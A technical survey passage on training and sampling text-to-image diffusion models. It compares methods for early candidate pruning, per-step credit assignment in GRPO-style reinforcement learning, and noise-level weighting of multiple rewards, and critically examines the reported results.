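In the example with the cups, the ceiling on the correlation between an early score and the final one is 0.40 for the initial noise and 0.72 after the first step. Conversely, if an early score correlates at 0.7 with the final one, at least 49% of the variance in the final score was already fixed and could not be changed by fresh noise. (This is exact for ordinary correlation, but only a guide for rank correlation.) With a deterministic sampler the ceiling is always 1, so a low correlation only means that the scorer can't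 yet predict the outcome.

*Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) reports rank correlations between the scores of previews and those of finished images, using measures such as CLIP similarity. The correlations exceeded 0.7 after five steps for ordinary multi-step models, and 0.95 after the first step for distilled models such as FLUX.1-schnell, which are trained to generate in very few steps. Each step of a distilled model covers a much larger range of noise levels, so the higher correlations do not mean that its choices are fixed at a higher σ.

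*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) measured how often a search would discard the best candidate, which a correlation also doesn't show. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with deterministic samplers. When the search kept the four highest-scoring of eight candidates a quarter of the way through generation, the one with the best final score was among them about 80% of the time. When it kept the top two of four at the midpoint, the figure was about 90%. Random choice would give 50% in both cases. ImageReward's early scores tracked its final scores better than HPS's did at most steps.

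The "winner" here is the image that the same reward model scores highest at the end, which is not necessarily the most accurate one. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, this pruning raised the average ImageReward from 1.336 to 1.380 compared with finishing four candidates and choosing the best, using the same amount of compute for generation. The GenEval score stayed at 0.747.

Early pruning loses almost nothing with a better scorer. Fan and colleagues started eight candidates on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, kept four after 20% of the steps and two after 40%, and chose between the finished pair. Using Keystone's questions to score the candidates, they reached 0.819 on GenEval with 144 network evaluations, compared with 0.820 with 320 evaluations when they finished all eight. With ImageReward as the scorer, the same pruning lowered GenEval from 0.767 to 0.751. The early previews were identical for both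 scorers, so the extra loss came from the scorer.

These successes mostly concern objects, counts and positions. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for aesthetic quality, which depends more on detail that forms late. But when candidates branch from a shared state, waiting for that detail can leave them too similar to tell apart. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (2025) found this in autoregressive image generators, where early images were also too blurred to judge. Its reward model therefore first checks whether an image is clear enough to score. *From Scale to Speed* (2026), which applies early selection to image editing, first rejects candidates that fall below a fixed minimum score. Because later previews predict final quality better, a later check keeps only candidates that score close to the best so far.

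## Dividing the credit for one reward among the steps

Reinforcement learning improves an image model by having it generate pictures, scoring them, and making the steps behind the good ones more likely. Each picture gets a single score, but ten or more denoising steps produced it, and some of them may have made it worse. Dividing the score among the steps is called credit assignment. The simplest method gives every step the same credit, while newer methods try to use the gradual way images take shape.

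### The same credit for every step

For training, each denoising step is an action. A stochastic sampler computes a mean for the next state and adds Gaussian noise, so the state it reaches has a known probability, which training can raise or lower.

Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt, usually 24, and converts their scores into advantages:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

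It then uses A for every step of the run. If A is positive, training shifts the mean of each step towards the state that the sampler drew there, and if A is negative, it shifts the mean away. Written out, training maximises the average over all images and steps of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A) − β·D

Here ρ is the step's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the model that generated the image. Clipping removes the incentive to change this ratio by more than c in one round. D is a KL divergence that measures how far the model has moved from the original, and β sets how strongly training penalises this distance.

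Suppose a four-step run passes through five states, and finishing the image from each state without further noise gives scores of 0.50, 0.70, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.82. The first step raised the score by 0.20, the second lowered it by 0.05, the third raised it by 0.15, and the fourth raised it by only 0.02. A second run from the same initial noise scores 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.66. The two final scores have a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the first run's advantage is +1 and the second's is −1. Flow-GRPO gives every step its run's advantage, so it reinforces the first run's harmful second step as strongly as its helpful first step. It also discourages the second run's second step, which raised the score by 0.10.

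Giving every step the same reward causes errors in credit that are mostly random, though several papers describe this as rewarding mistakes. The sampler draws new noise independently at each step, so the effects of the other steps average out over many runs, and an action that tends to lower the final score will tend to get a below-average advantage. The errors mainly slow learning. If a step accounts for 2% of the variance in the final score, the other 98% is noise in that step's training signal. Better credit assignment should therefore shorten training, but it won't necessarily produce a better final model.

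### Crediting each step with its gain

Savani and colleagues replaced the final score with the change in score at each step. Their method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, works as follows:

1. Generate a group of images from the same initial noise with a stochastic sampler.
2. From every intermediate state, estimate the finished image with five deterministic substeps and score it.
3. Subtract the score before each step from the score after it. The difference is the step's gain.
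4. Normalise the gains and use each one as the advantage of its own step.

The gains add up to the total improvement, which is 0.20 − 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.32 for the first run above. All runs share the same initial noise and therefore the same starting score, so a larger total always means a better final image. Rewarding the intermediate scores themselves would favour previews that look good early, regardless of how the final image turned out.

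A gain would be exactly its step's advantage if the intermediate scores equalled the expected final score V_t, but the substeps only estimate V_t.

Normalisation can be joint, with one mean and standard deviation for all the gains in the group, or separate for each step. The table shows the first run's advantages under each method.

| Step | Gain, first run | Gain, second run | Uniform credit | Gains, joint | Gains, per step |
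|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +1 | +1.8 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +1 | −1.4 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.15 | +0.03 | +1 | +1.1 | +1 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |

Per-step normalisation makes the trivial difference at step 4 count as much as the large one at step 1. Joint normalisation preserves their relative sizes, but it gives the first run a negative advantage at step 4, even though that run did better there than the second, because its gain at that step is below the mean for all steps. The resulting offset is nearly the same for every run, so it has no effect on average, but it adds randomness when groups are small.

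Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 10 sampling steps. They used PickScore as the reward on two sets of prompts, and ImageReward and UnifiedReward (a vision-language model that rates images) on one set each. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four settings and reached a better final reward in three. Joint normalisation gave the early steps more influence because their gains are larger.

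The two methods' final models differed less than their learning curves did. Without classifier-free guidance, training on PickScore raised the GenEval score from 0.28 to 0.60 with either method. With guidance, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.71 under Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and to 0.68 under Flow-GRPO. Most of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO's advantage came from counting (0.70 against 0.64) and position (0.29 against 0.24).

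Each training round takes longer, because a 10-step run needs 50 additional substeps and more scoring. Generation and scoring took 1.8 times as long with PickScore and 3.8 times as long with ImageReward. Savani and colleagues still report that training converged in 20–40% less time overall, because it needed only one-third to one-half as many rounds.

A longer run, trained directly on the GenEval score for 400 GPU hours, reached 0.87. The paper compares this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, which is a poor baseline because other teams report 0.95 to 0.97 for it on the same model. Savani and colleagues also found that Flow-GRPO became unstable when they trained it to render text. Another team reached 96% text accuracy with it, so the instability may depend on the settings.

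In the ablations, the model learned faster with joint normalisation than with per-step normalisation, but both reached similar final rewards. Using 2, 5 or 8 substeps gave almost the same curves, although the main text describes estimates from one to three substeps as too noisy. Giving each step partial credit for later gains, with a discount of 5% per step, did not help significantly.

The paper also cites a theorem that pursuing the largest immediate gain is nearly optimal if steps never lower the reward and later steps add less than earlier ones. But the reward dips repeatedly in the paper's own runs, which violates the first condition, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

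### Isolating one step at a time

Another way to find a step's effect is to make it the only random step. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu et al., 2025) follows a deterministic run to a chosen step, takes that step several times with different noise, and finishes every branch deterministically. Any difference in the branches' final scores must then come from the noise at that step, and the reward model only has to score finished images. The method uses four initial noises per prompt, with six branches each, and compares only branches that share an initial noise. For a 10-step run, sampling takes about 4.5 times as much computation as in Flow-GRPO.

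Their second change costs almost nothing. Flow-GRPO's sampler adds noise with standard deviation

ν = a·√(σ/(1 − σ))·√Δσ

where Δσ is the drop in noise level during the step and a is usually 0.7. (The formula is infinite at σ = 1, so the first step needs a cap.) He and colleagues multiply each step's training signal by ν, scaled so that the average weight is 1.

After normalisation, a step's contribution to the gradient is proportional to √(Δσ(1 − σ)/σ), which is largest near the end of the run. On a 10-step schedule with a shift of 3, it is about 12 times as large at the ninth step as at the second. Multiplying by the weight ν leaves a factor of Δσ, which is equal for all steps if the noise levels are evenly spaced. A shift of 3 makes the spacing uneven, so the ninth step still has about four times the influence of the second. The weights therefore reduce an accidental bias towards late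 steps, but they don't measure where choices are made.

After 3,800 training steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.88. Flow-GRPO needed 5,600 steps to reach 0.95, and TempFlow-GRPO needed about 2,000. In an ablation at 1,200 steps, the noise weights had the largest effect, raising the score from 0.82 to 0.92, although they required the least extra computation. Branching added about 0.05, and comparing runs with the same initial noise added about 0.02.

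*Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each step by the sum of its own preview score and the discounted scores of all later previews. This favours early steps because their sums contain more terms. If every preview in a 10-step run had the same score and the discount were negligible, the first step would have ten times the weight of the last.

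### Choosing which steps to train

Some methods train on only part of the run. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes Granular-GRPO, which branches at one step at a time but trains only the first half of the steps, because the researchers expected little improvement from the later ones. They also noticed that finishing a branch with a different number of steps keeps the content but changes the details, sometimes enough to change which branch scores higher. They therefore finish each branch at several step sizes and add up the advantages.

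*MixGRPO* (2025) samples stochastically inside a moving window of steps and deterministically outside it, and trains only the steps inside. The window shifts from early to late steps as training proceeds, so training eventually covers every part of the run.

In *E-GRPO* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues observe that noise at later steps often produces nearly identical images, so they combine several of these steps into one larger stochastic step. They combine just enough steps for the noise to pass a threshold and keep the rest of the run deterministic. *Pave-GRPO* (2026) instead splits the steps of a short run into smaller fragments for training.

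Zhang and colleagues compared most of these methods on FLUX.1-dev. DanceGRPO, which is closely related to Flow-GRPO, is the example of uniform credit. The last two columns come from separate runs trained on HPS and CLIP together.

| Method | HPS, trained on HPS | CLIP, trained on HPS | HPS, trained on both | ImageReward, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.311 | 0.388 | 0.311 | 1.089 |
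| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.375 | 0.331 | 1.128 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.358 | 0.363 | 1.436 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 0.382 | 0.357 | 0.310 | 1.106 |
| Granular-GRPO | 0.385 | 0.355 | 0.377 | 1.490 |
| E-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.382 | 1.494 |

All the newer methods beat uniform credit when trained on HPS alone, but the differences among them are small, and the table has no error margins. E-GRPO's lead comes from tests run by its own developers. TempFlow-GRPO's results with both rewards nearly match the untrained model's, which suggests that this run failed to train, not that the method is weak.

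### Giving a step credit for what follows

A step can also matter by making later improvements possible. TP-GRPO, the method in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, computes gains like those in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, but completes every intermediate state by running all the remaining steps deterministically. It then identifies turning points, where the score stops moving against the overall trend of the run and starts moving with it. A turning point gets credit for the whole change in score from that point to the final image.

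In the five-state example, the overall trend is upward. The second step goes against it and the third follows it, so the third step is a turning point and its credit rises from 0.15 to 0.82 − 0.65 = 0.17. The first step has no predecessor, so it only needs to agree with the trend to qualify, and its credit rises from 0.20 to 0.32. The credits now add up to 0.46 rather than 0.32 because the method counts some later gains twice.

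The TP-GRPO team reran Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium under the same conditions. On GenEval, the two versions of TP-GRPO scored 0.971 and 0.973, compared with 0.967 for Flow-GRPO. On PickScore, they scored 24.7, compared with 24.0. In a PickScore run without the KL penalty, TP-GRPO needed about 700 training steps to match Flow-GRPO at 2,300. TP-GRPO also did better when both methods trained for the same amount of time.

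These results do not show that long-term credit helps, because no ablation removed the turning points while keeping the gains. Savani and colleagues tested a similar idea, partial credit for later gains, and found no significant benefit.

### Whether early steps matter more or just receive more noise

He and colleagues measured the spread of PickScore when only one step was random, using 200 prompts with 24 images each. The spread was largest when the random step was one of the first three and close to zero when it was near the end. It closely followed the amount of noise the sampler added, which was also greatest near the start, as in Fan and colleagues' test. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the important choices happen in the early steps.

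E-GRPO's measure of how much a step explores has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues call it entropy, but they calculate it from ν alone, so it would be the same for any prompt, image or reward. A "high-entropy" step is therefore one with a lot of added noise.

The next table gives the values from two samplers' formulas for a 10-step run with a shift of 3. Savani and colleagues designed the alternative sampler to produce cleaner images.

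| Step | σ before and after | Flow-GRPO's added noise | As a share of the noise that should remain | Alternative sampler's added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.74 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.44 | 54% | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.35 | 53% | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.56 → 0.43 | 0.29 | 68% | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.43 → 0.25 | 0.26 | 102% | 0.17 |

Flow-GRPO's sampler adds nearly three times as much noise at step 2 as at step 9. But step 9 adds the most relative to the noise that should remain after the step, and its new noise alone slightly exceeds that amount. The sampler's correction does not fully compensate when steps are this large, and by the sampler's formula the state ends up with about a quarter more noise than it should.

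This may explain a result in *DenseGRPO*, which also measures the gain at each step. At the usual setting of a = 0.7, nearly all samples had negative gains in the late steps. Noise that the model has no time to remove makes every image worse, so comparing the images teaches the model little about which choices are better. DenseGRPO therefore adjusts the amount of noise separately at each step until positive and negative gains are more balanced.

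A few experiments vary the noise and the position in the run separately, at least in part:

- Zhang and colleagues added noise at step 6 of 16. With the ordinary amount, the images were hard to tell apart. When they merged the step with the following ones, which allowed more noise, the images varied about as much as those from the first steps. At least part of the early advantage therefore comes from the noise. But step 6 is still in the first half of the run, and merging also leaves the model fewer steps to repair the image.
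- They also trained separate models on different parts of the run. HPS reached 0.391 with the first eight steps, 0.370 with the first four, 0.366 with all sixteen and 0.357 with the last eight. The figure for the first eight is identical to the main E-GRPO result, so these runs presumably used merged steps, which would have reduced the difference in noise. Early steps still did better. But the last eight alone produced more than half of the improvement over the untrained model's 0.311, and slightly beat DanceGRPO.
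- Savani and colleagues' alternative sampler adds no noise at the first step and the most around the middle. (The main text states that it adds the most at the start, but the formula gives zero there.) Stepwise-Flow-GRPO still learned faster than Flow-GRPO when both used this sampler. Its advantage therefore does not depend on heavy early noise, though the paper does not report how the gains were distributed over the steps in these runs.

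The benefit of leaving out late steps has a third possible explanation. Ordinary training gives late steps much larger gradients, so removing them could help even if early and late steps were equally important.

Prompt-switching experiments avoid the problem because they can use a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise. In these experiments, many attributes became fixed in the first half of the run. Early steps therefore probably do settle more of what these rewards measure, but the reward spreads in the reinforcement-learning papers exaggerate the difference by an unknown amount.

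A direct test would repeat He and colleagues' branching experiment with the added noise equalized across steps. It would need two versions, one adding the same absolute amount at each step and one adding the same share of the remaining noise, because the table shows that these two measures can rank the steps differently. If the early steps had the largest spread in both versions, differences in added noise could not explain it.

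### Choosing a method and recognising a wrong choice

Noise weights and shared initial noise are a sensible starting point, since they require no extra images and the weights had the largest effect in He and colleagues' ablation. Gains are worth adding if the reward model is fast. When Savani and colleagues used a large vision-language model as the scorer, evaluation alone took 115 seconds per round, compared with 49 for Flow-GRPO. Gains also suit rewards that change gradually, because with a strict pass-or-fail score, most steps have a gain of zero.

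Branching shows most clearly how much each step contributed to the reward, and it needs no previews, but it multiplies the computation needed for sampling. Training only the early steps saves computation and is reasonable when the reward mainly reflects layout or the number of objects. It is riskier when the reward depends on fine detail, and researchers have to find the useful range of steps separately for each reward.

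Several signs during training suggest that the method or its settings are wrong:

- **The trained score rises while others fall.** In the runs trained only on HPS, E-GRPO raised HPS from 0.311 to 0.391, but CLIP fell from 0.388 to 0.355. When the TP-GRPO team trained a branching-only version of TempFlow-GRPO on GenEval, it scored 0.970, but DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell from 3.83 to 3.40. Flow-GRPO reached almost the same GenEval score with a DeQA of 3.86.
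- **The scores at a step are almost identical.** Dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into strong training signals. Shao and colleagues show a group with a standard deviation of 0.0008. Joint normalisation or leaving the step out avoids this.
- **Nearly all the gains at a step are negative.** The sampler is probably adding more noise than the remaining steps can remove.
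- **Training images look grainier than deterministic ones from the same model.** The reward model is then partly scoring the sampler's leftover noise. A cleaner sampler sped up learning for both Flow-GRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.
- **Progress stalls after the training window has been narrowed.** In TP-GRPO's tests with 10-step runs, training on eight steps worked better than training on all of them, but four steps gave much worse results.

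## Using several rewards, each at the steps where it is informative

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as scores for agreement with the prompt, human preference and legible text. They usually add these rewards together, using the same weights at every noise level. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), for example, weights all rewards equally in its multi-reward experiments. But the rewards depend on different properties, and the model fixes those properties at different steps of generation.

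"Human preference" is itself a mixture of aesthetic appeal and how well the image matches the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* notes that PickScore depends far more on aesthetic appeal than on the details of the prompt, partly because the people who labeled its training data gave only an overall judgment. ImageReward gives more weight to the prompt. The two scores can therefore settle at different steps of the same run, so there is no single step at which "preference" is decided.

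Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Weighting*, found such differences in a small model that generates 32×32 images. They tested six rewards and multiplied the training loss by σ^p, so a larger p puts more emphasis on high noise. Rewards for recognisable cars generally worked best with more emphasis on high noise than a reward for realistic edges, which worked best near p = 2. The best setting also depended on the model's existing abilities. A reward for handwritten sevens, which the model had never seen, worked best near p = 2 as well, although it concerns layout and identity. For three rewards, moving the emphasis from high to low noise during training worked better than the best fixed setting.

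### How far a reward separates good states from ordinary ones

Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, estimate a separate timing for each reward. They start with an imaginary version of the model that produces each image in proportion to its score. If r is the reward and Z is its average over the model's images, this "tilted" distribution is

p⁺(x_0) = (r(x_0)/Z) · p(x_0)

Reweighting a model's distribution by a reward makes an image with twice the average score twice as likely as before. When the same amount of noise is added to images from the original and reweighted distributions, the difference between the distributions grows from zero at pure noise to its maximum at no noise. The reward is informative at the noise levels where this difference grows fastest.

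The ratio of the two densities at a noisy state turns out to be V_t/Z, where V_t is the expected final score from that state. Chen and colleagues summarise this ratio with the Rényi divergence of order α:

S_t = 1/(α − 1) · log E⁺[(V_t/Z)^(α−1)]

E⁺ is an average over noisy states from the tilted distribution. As α approaches 1, this becomes the more familiar KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. A handful of trial images can all score zero, however, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. With α = 2, the setting in all the training experiments, the average comes before the logarithm, and the formula reduces to

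S_t = log(1 + Var(V_t)/Z²)

The variance is over the model's own noisy states, so S_t measures how much of the final score is already fixed, relative to the average score. For example, a pass-or-fail reward might pass half of all images. At a noise level where half the states have a 70% chance of passing and the rest have a 30% chance, Var(V_t) is 0.04 and S_t is log 1.16, or 0.15. For finished images, S_t is log 2, or 0.69.

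The gain of a step is the increase in S_t over that step, G_t = S_(t−1) − S_t. The gains add up to the divergence between the two distributions of finished images, so no part of it is counted twice. In the exact version, the gains are never negative, because adding the same noise to two distributions cannot make them easier to distinguish.

### What the estimator measures in practice

Chen and colleagues first tried to estimate S_t from the model's own images, but the curves were too jagged to use, even with 16 times as many completions. They therefore used pictures from a stronger generator, GPT Image 1.5, in place of the tilted distribution:

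1. Generate eight pictures per prompt with the stronger model and encode them as latents.
2. Add noise to each picture at every level of the schedule.
3. Let the model that is to be trained finish the image 16 times from each noisy state, and average the scores.
4. Average over the pictures, take the logarithm, and subtract the values at neighbouring noise levels. Set any negative gain to zero.

This is a renoising experiment in which one model supplies the picture and another finishes it. With α = 2, and apart from the clipping, the gains for a prompt add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the stronger model's average score to the weaker model's. The curve shows where the stronger model's advantage disappears as the noise increases. The reported totals fit this reading. Untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.129 on rendering text, so a stronger model with a perfect score of 1 would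 give a total of log(1/0.129), or about 2.0. The measured total was 2.3.

That differs from the divergence in the theory. For PickScore, the total was 0.209 with the stronger model's images and 0.001 with the model's own. The totals for CLIPScore and HPSv2 also differed, by factors of about 15 and 25. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values to the scarcity of good images among the model's own samples. But the formula also gives a tiny value when a score varies little around its mean, such as 0.001 for a mean of 0.77 and an assumed standard deviation of 0.025. Their error bound requires the stronger model's output to be close to the tilted distribution, and these figures suggest that it is far away. The curves may still be useful for timing, but the theorem about gains does not guarantee it.

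### From gains to a table of weights

ReCAST turns the curves into a matrix W with one row per reward and one column per step. Each row must add up to the share of influence the user chose for that reward, and each column must add up to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, so every step gets the same total weight. Within those limits, a reward should get more weight at the steps where its gain is large.

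Suppose there are three steps and two equally important rewards, one for counting objects and one for general preference. The gains in this table are invented.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: gain | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Preference: gain | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Counting: gain divided by its mean | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Preference: gain divided by its mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
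| Counting: exponential | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 | |
| Preference: exponential | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 | |
| Counting: weight | 0.244 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| Preference: weight | 0.090 | 0.167 | 0.244 | 0.5 |

Dividing by the mean removes the size of each reward's total gain and keeps only the timing of the gain. The exponential makes every entry positive. The last two rows come from scaling each column to add up to 1/3. In the early column, for example, counting's share is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 73%, so its weight is 73% of 1/3, or 0.244. Both rows then add up to one half, so the calculation is finished. Usually they do not, and the Sinkhorn algorithm is needed to rescale rows and columns in turn until both sets of totals are right. If counting were twice as important as preference, its weights would be 0.286, 0.230 and 0.150.

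The preference reward gets most of its weight at late steps, even though its gains are flat across steps, because the counting reward takes up most of the weight at the early step. A high late weight in this matrix is therefore not evidence that a reward depends on late steps. Without the column rule, the preference reward would keep a weight of 0.167 at every step, and the early step would receive half of all the weight.

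Training then multiplies each reward by T·W, which here gives counting 73% of the influence early, 50% in the middle and 27% late. ReCAST uses the training method of *DiffusionNFT*, which scores finished images, adds noise to them again and minimises

r‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)‖v⁻ − v‖²

Here v is the true velocity, v⁺ lies between the old model's prediction and the new one's, and v⁻ is the mirror image of v⁺ on the other side of the old prediction. A high reward pulls the new model towards the velocity that leads to the image, and a low reward pushes it away. Each noise level is a separate prediction problem, so the reward r can be a different mixture of rewards at each level.

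### The measured curves

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the gains for GenEval, text rendering and ImageReward were concentrated at the noisy end of the run, while those for CLIPScore, HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score were nearly uniform across steps. ImageReward's largest gain was 2.12 times its average. This split roughly matches what the scores measure, although CLIPScore also depends on the prompt. GenEval and text rendering each used their own prompts and 25 steps, so their results are less directly comparable with those of the other five scores, which shared 80 prompts and a 10-step schedule.

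The curves that Chen and colleagues used for training on text rendering differ less in timing. All four peak between the ninth and eleventh of 25 steps (σ ≈ 0.79–0.86 with the usual shift of 3), with PickScore and HPSv2 peaking two steps after CLIPScore and text rendering. When they replaced GPT Image 1.5 with Nano Banana Pro, the curves kept similar shapes, with correlations of 0.85–0.92, but individual peaks moved by up to two steps, so changing the generator can shift a peak as much as changing the reward does.

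The curves also come from the untrained model. After training, the total gain over the four rewards had fallen to 3% of its original value, meaning the trained model scored almost as well as GPT Image 1.5 on them. ReCAST still uses the original timing, but Ma and colleagues found that the best timing changes during training.

### Training results

Chen and colleagues compared ReCAST with fixed weights in two settings. Both used CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore, plus a fourth reward, which was for text rendering in one setting and GenEval in the other. In each setting they tried five sets of priorities with three random seeds, which gives 15 matched pairs of runs. The table shows average scores and the number of pairs in which ReCAST did better. Training did not use the last four scores.

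| Score | Text: fixed | Text: ReCAST | Wins | GenEval: fixed | GenEval: ReCAST | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 2.867 | 2.920 | 11 | 2.881 | 2.878 | 7 |
| CLIPScore | 0.313 | 0.320 | 13 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 6 |
| HPSv2 | 0.288 | 0.303 | 12 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 5 |
| PickScore | 0.888 | 0.899 | 15 | 0.911 | 0.908 | 6 |
| Text or GenEval | 0.893 | 0.900 | 9 | 0.873 | 0.874 | 9 |
| ImageReward | 1.422 | 1.482 | 13 | 1.198 | 1.289 | 9 |
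| Aesthetic | 5.486 | 5.578 | 12 | 5.864 | 5.968 | 10 |
| HPSv3 | 12.74 | 13.14 | 11 | 8.02 | 8.58 | 10 |
| UnifiedReward-2 | 3.154 | 3.176 | 11 | 2.671 | 2.705 | 9 |

In the text setting, ReCAST improved every average. The weighted total rose by 0.053, with a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds, so the gain is promising but uncertain. The text score was expected to benefit most from weight at early steps, but it hardly changed.

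With GenEval, the methods tied on the training rewards, but ReCAST had higher averages on all four held-out scores. Chen and colleagues read this as better generalisation, but the evidence is weak. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 15 about 15% of the time, and the four scores are not independent of each other. Much of the ImageReward advantage comes from the set of priorities that doubled HPSv2, where the runs with fixed weights varied enormously between seeds. Leaving that set out reduces the advantage from 0.09 to about 0.02. ReCAST scored higher on HPSv3 under all five sets, though both methods scored below the untrained model's 9.19.

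In a separate test, a multimodal language model compared pairs of images for 1,000 text-rendering prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. It chose ReCAST's image 57% of the time on average, ranging from 48% to 65% depending on the priorities. The paper also used this judge to select example images from GenEval, but did not report the overall win rate there.

In an ablation with one seed, about two-thirds of the improvement in the text setting came from the reward-specific timing and the rest from the rule that every step gets equal weight. No run swapped the curves between rewards or reversed them, so some other uneven weighting might have worked just as well.

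Huang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Synergy*, did test a reversed schedule. They trained a FLUX-based model to place a particular subject, such as someone's cat, in new scenes, using one reward for following the prompt and another for preserving the subject's identity. Their hand-set schedule gave the prompt reward 70% of the weight early and 30% late. This is an earlier case of reward-specific timing, although Chen and colleagues describe theirs as the first they know of. ReCAST adds a way to estimate the schedule.

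| Weights | Identity (DINO) | Prompt and preference (HPSv3) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.760 | 7.87 |
| Equal at every step | 0.861 | 4.12 |
| 1.5 times as much for the prompt at every step | 0.801 | 7.56 |
| Prompt early, identity late | 0.795 | 7.95 |
| Identity early, prompt late | 0.605 | 5.65 |

The reversed schedule ended below the untrained model on both scores, so the order mattered in this task. The good schedule beat fixed weights that favour the prompt by a much smaller margin. Adding a term that rewards images for doing well on both scores at once raised the results to 0.812 and 8.32.

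### Why two measurements of PickScore disagree

Savani and colleagues found the largest PickScore gains in the early steps, but ReCAST's curve for PickScore is nearly flat. Both results can be right because the two studies measured different things.

Savani and colleagues averaged the absolute change in score from one step to the next over the model's own runs. If a step raises the score by 0.10 in half of the runs and lowers it by 0.10 in the other half, its average absolute change is 0.10. ReCAST's estimator compares average scores before and after more noise is added, so increases and decreases that cancel out don't affect its result. The estimator shows where a better picture loses its advantage, while the absolute change shows where the scores of individual runs rise or fall.

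The heavy early noise in Flow-GRPO's sampler probably also inflates the first measurement, and Savani and colleagues' short completions are less accurate when they start from very noisy states. ReCAST averages 16 completions, which removes much of that variation. Savani and colleagues also used different prompts, GenEval's short lists of objects, for which composition probably accounts for more of the score.

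The variation between runs is more relevant for dividing credit within a run, provided that it reflects real changes in V_t, while ReCAST's question is more relevant for choosing the noise levels at which to train on finished images. Neither result gives the step at which PickScore becomes fixed.

### Comparing candidates at every step to improve aesthetics

Another approach keeps a single preference score but changes which images are compared. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of images, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. When the two images come from separate runs, they usually differ in layout, which can outweigh any difference in detail. An image may be preferred because it has the right animals in the right places, even though their legs have merged.

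Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, make the comparison within one run. At each step they draw four candidates for the next state from the same current state. A version of PickScore trained on noisy images picks the best candidate w and the worst candidate l, and training minimises

−log sigmoid(β[log(p_new(w)/p_old(w)) − log(p_new(l)/p_old(l))])

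where p_old is the original model and β limits how far the new one moves away from it. The run then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. Always continuing from the best or always from the worst gave much poorer models. On SDXL, the candidates after a single step were too similar to rank reliably, so the team let each one run for four steps before comparing them.

The candidates share a layout, so the method mostly teaches detail. On SDXL it raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36, compared with 6.02 for ordinary preference optimisation on finished images. On GenEval it raised the score from 53.4% to only 55.2%, while ordinary preference optimisation reached 59.6%. The same kind of preference data therefore improved different properties depending on when in the run the images were compared.

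Liang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on different parts of the run. The σ values assume its standard noise schedule.

| Part of the run trained | σ | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.53 | −0.163 | 5.365 |
| All | all levels | 19.77 | −0.453 | 5.111 |
| All but the first quarter | below 0.80 | 21.43 | 0.171 | 5.887 |
| Second and third quarters | 0.41–0.80 | 21.19 | 0.266 | 5.581 |
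| Second quarter only | 0.62–0.80 | 20.43 | −0.155 | 5.582 |
| Third quarter only | 0.41–0.62 | 20.60 | 0.104 | 5.336 |
| Last quarter only | below 0.41 | 20.61 | −0.182 | 5.413 |

Training the last quarter of the steps as well as the middle two raised the aesthetic score from 5.581 to 5.887 but lowered ImageReward from 0.266 to 0.171. Late steps therefore matter for aesthetics, and a developer who trained only the early half would miss this. Training the last quarter alone, however, brought almost no improvement. Liang and colleagues suggest that the third quarter is the critical range. Trained alone, it stood out on ImageReward, but its PickScore was no better than the last quarter's, and the second quarter had a better aesthetic score. The results have no error margins, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

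Including the first quarter of the steps made every score worse than before training. This is probably because the preference model is inaccurate at those steps, though it could also be that nothing relevant to preference happens in them. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the step-by-step method's preference model is inaccurate at high noise. With a reward model that works directly on noisy latents, training samples from high noise levels became important to the result.

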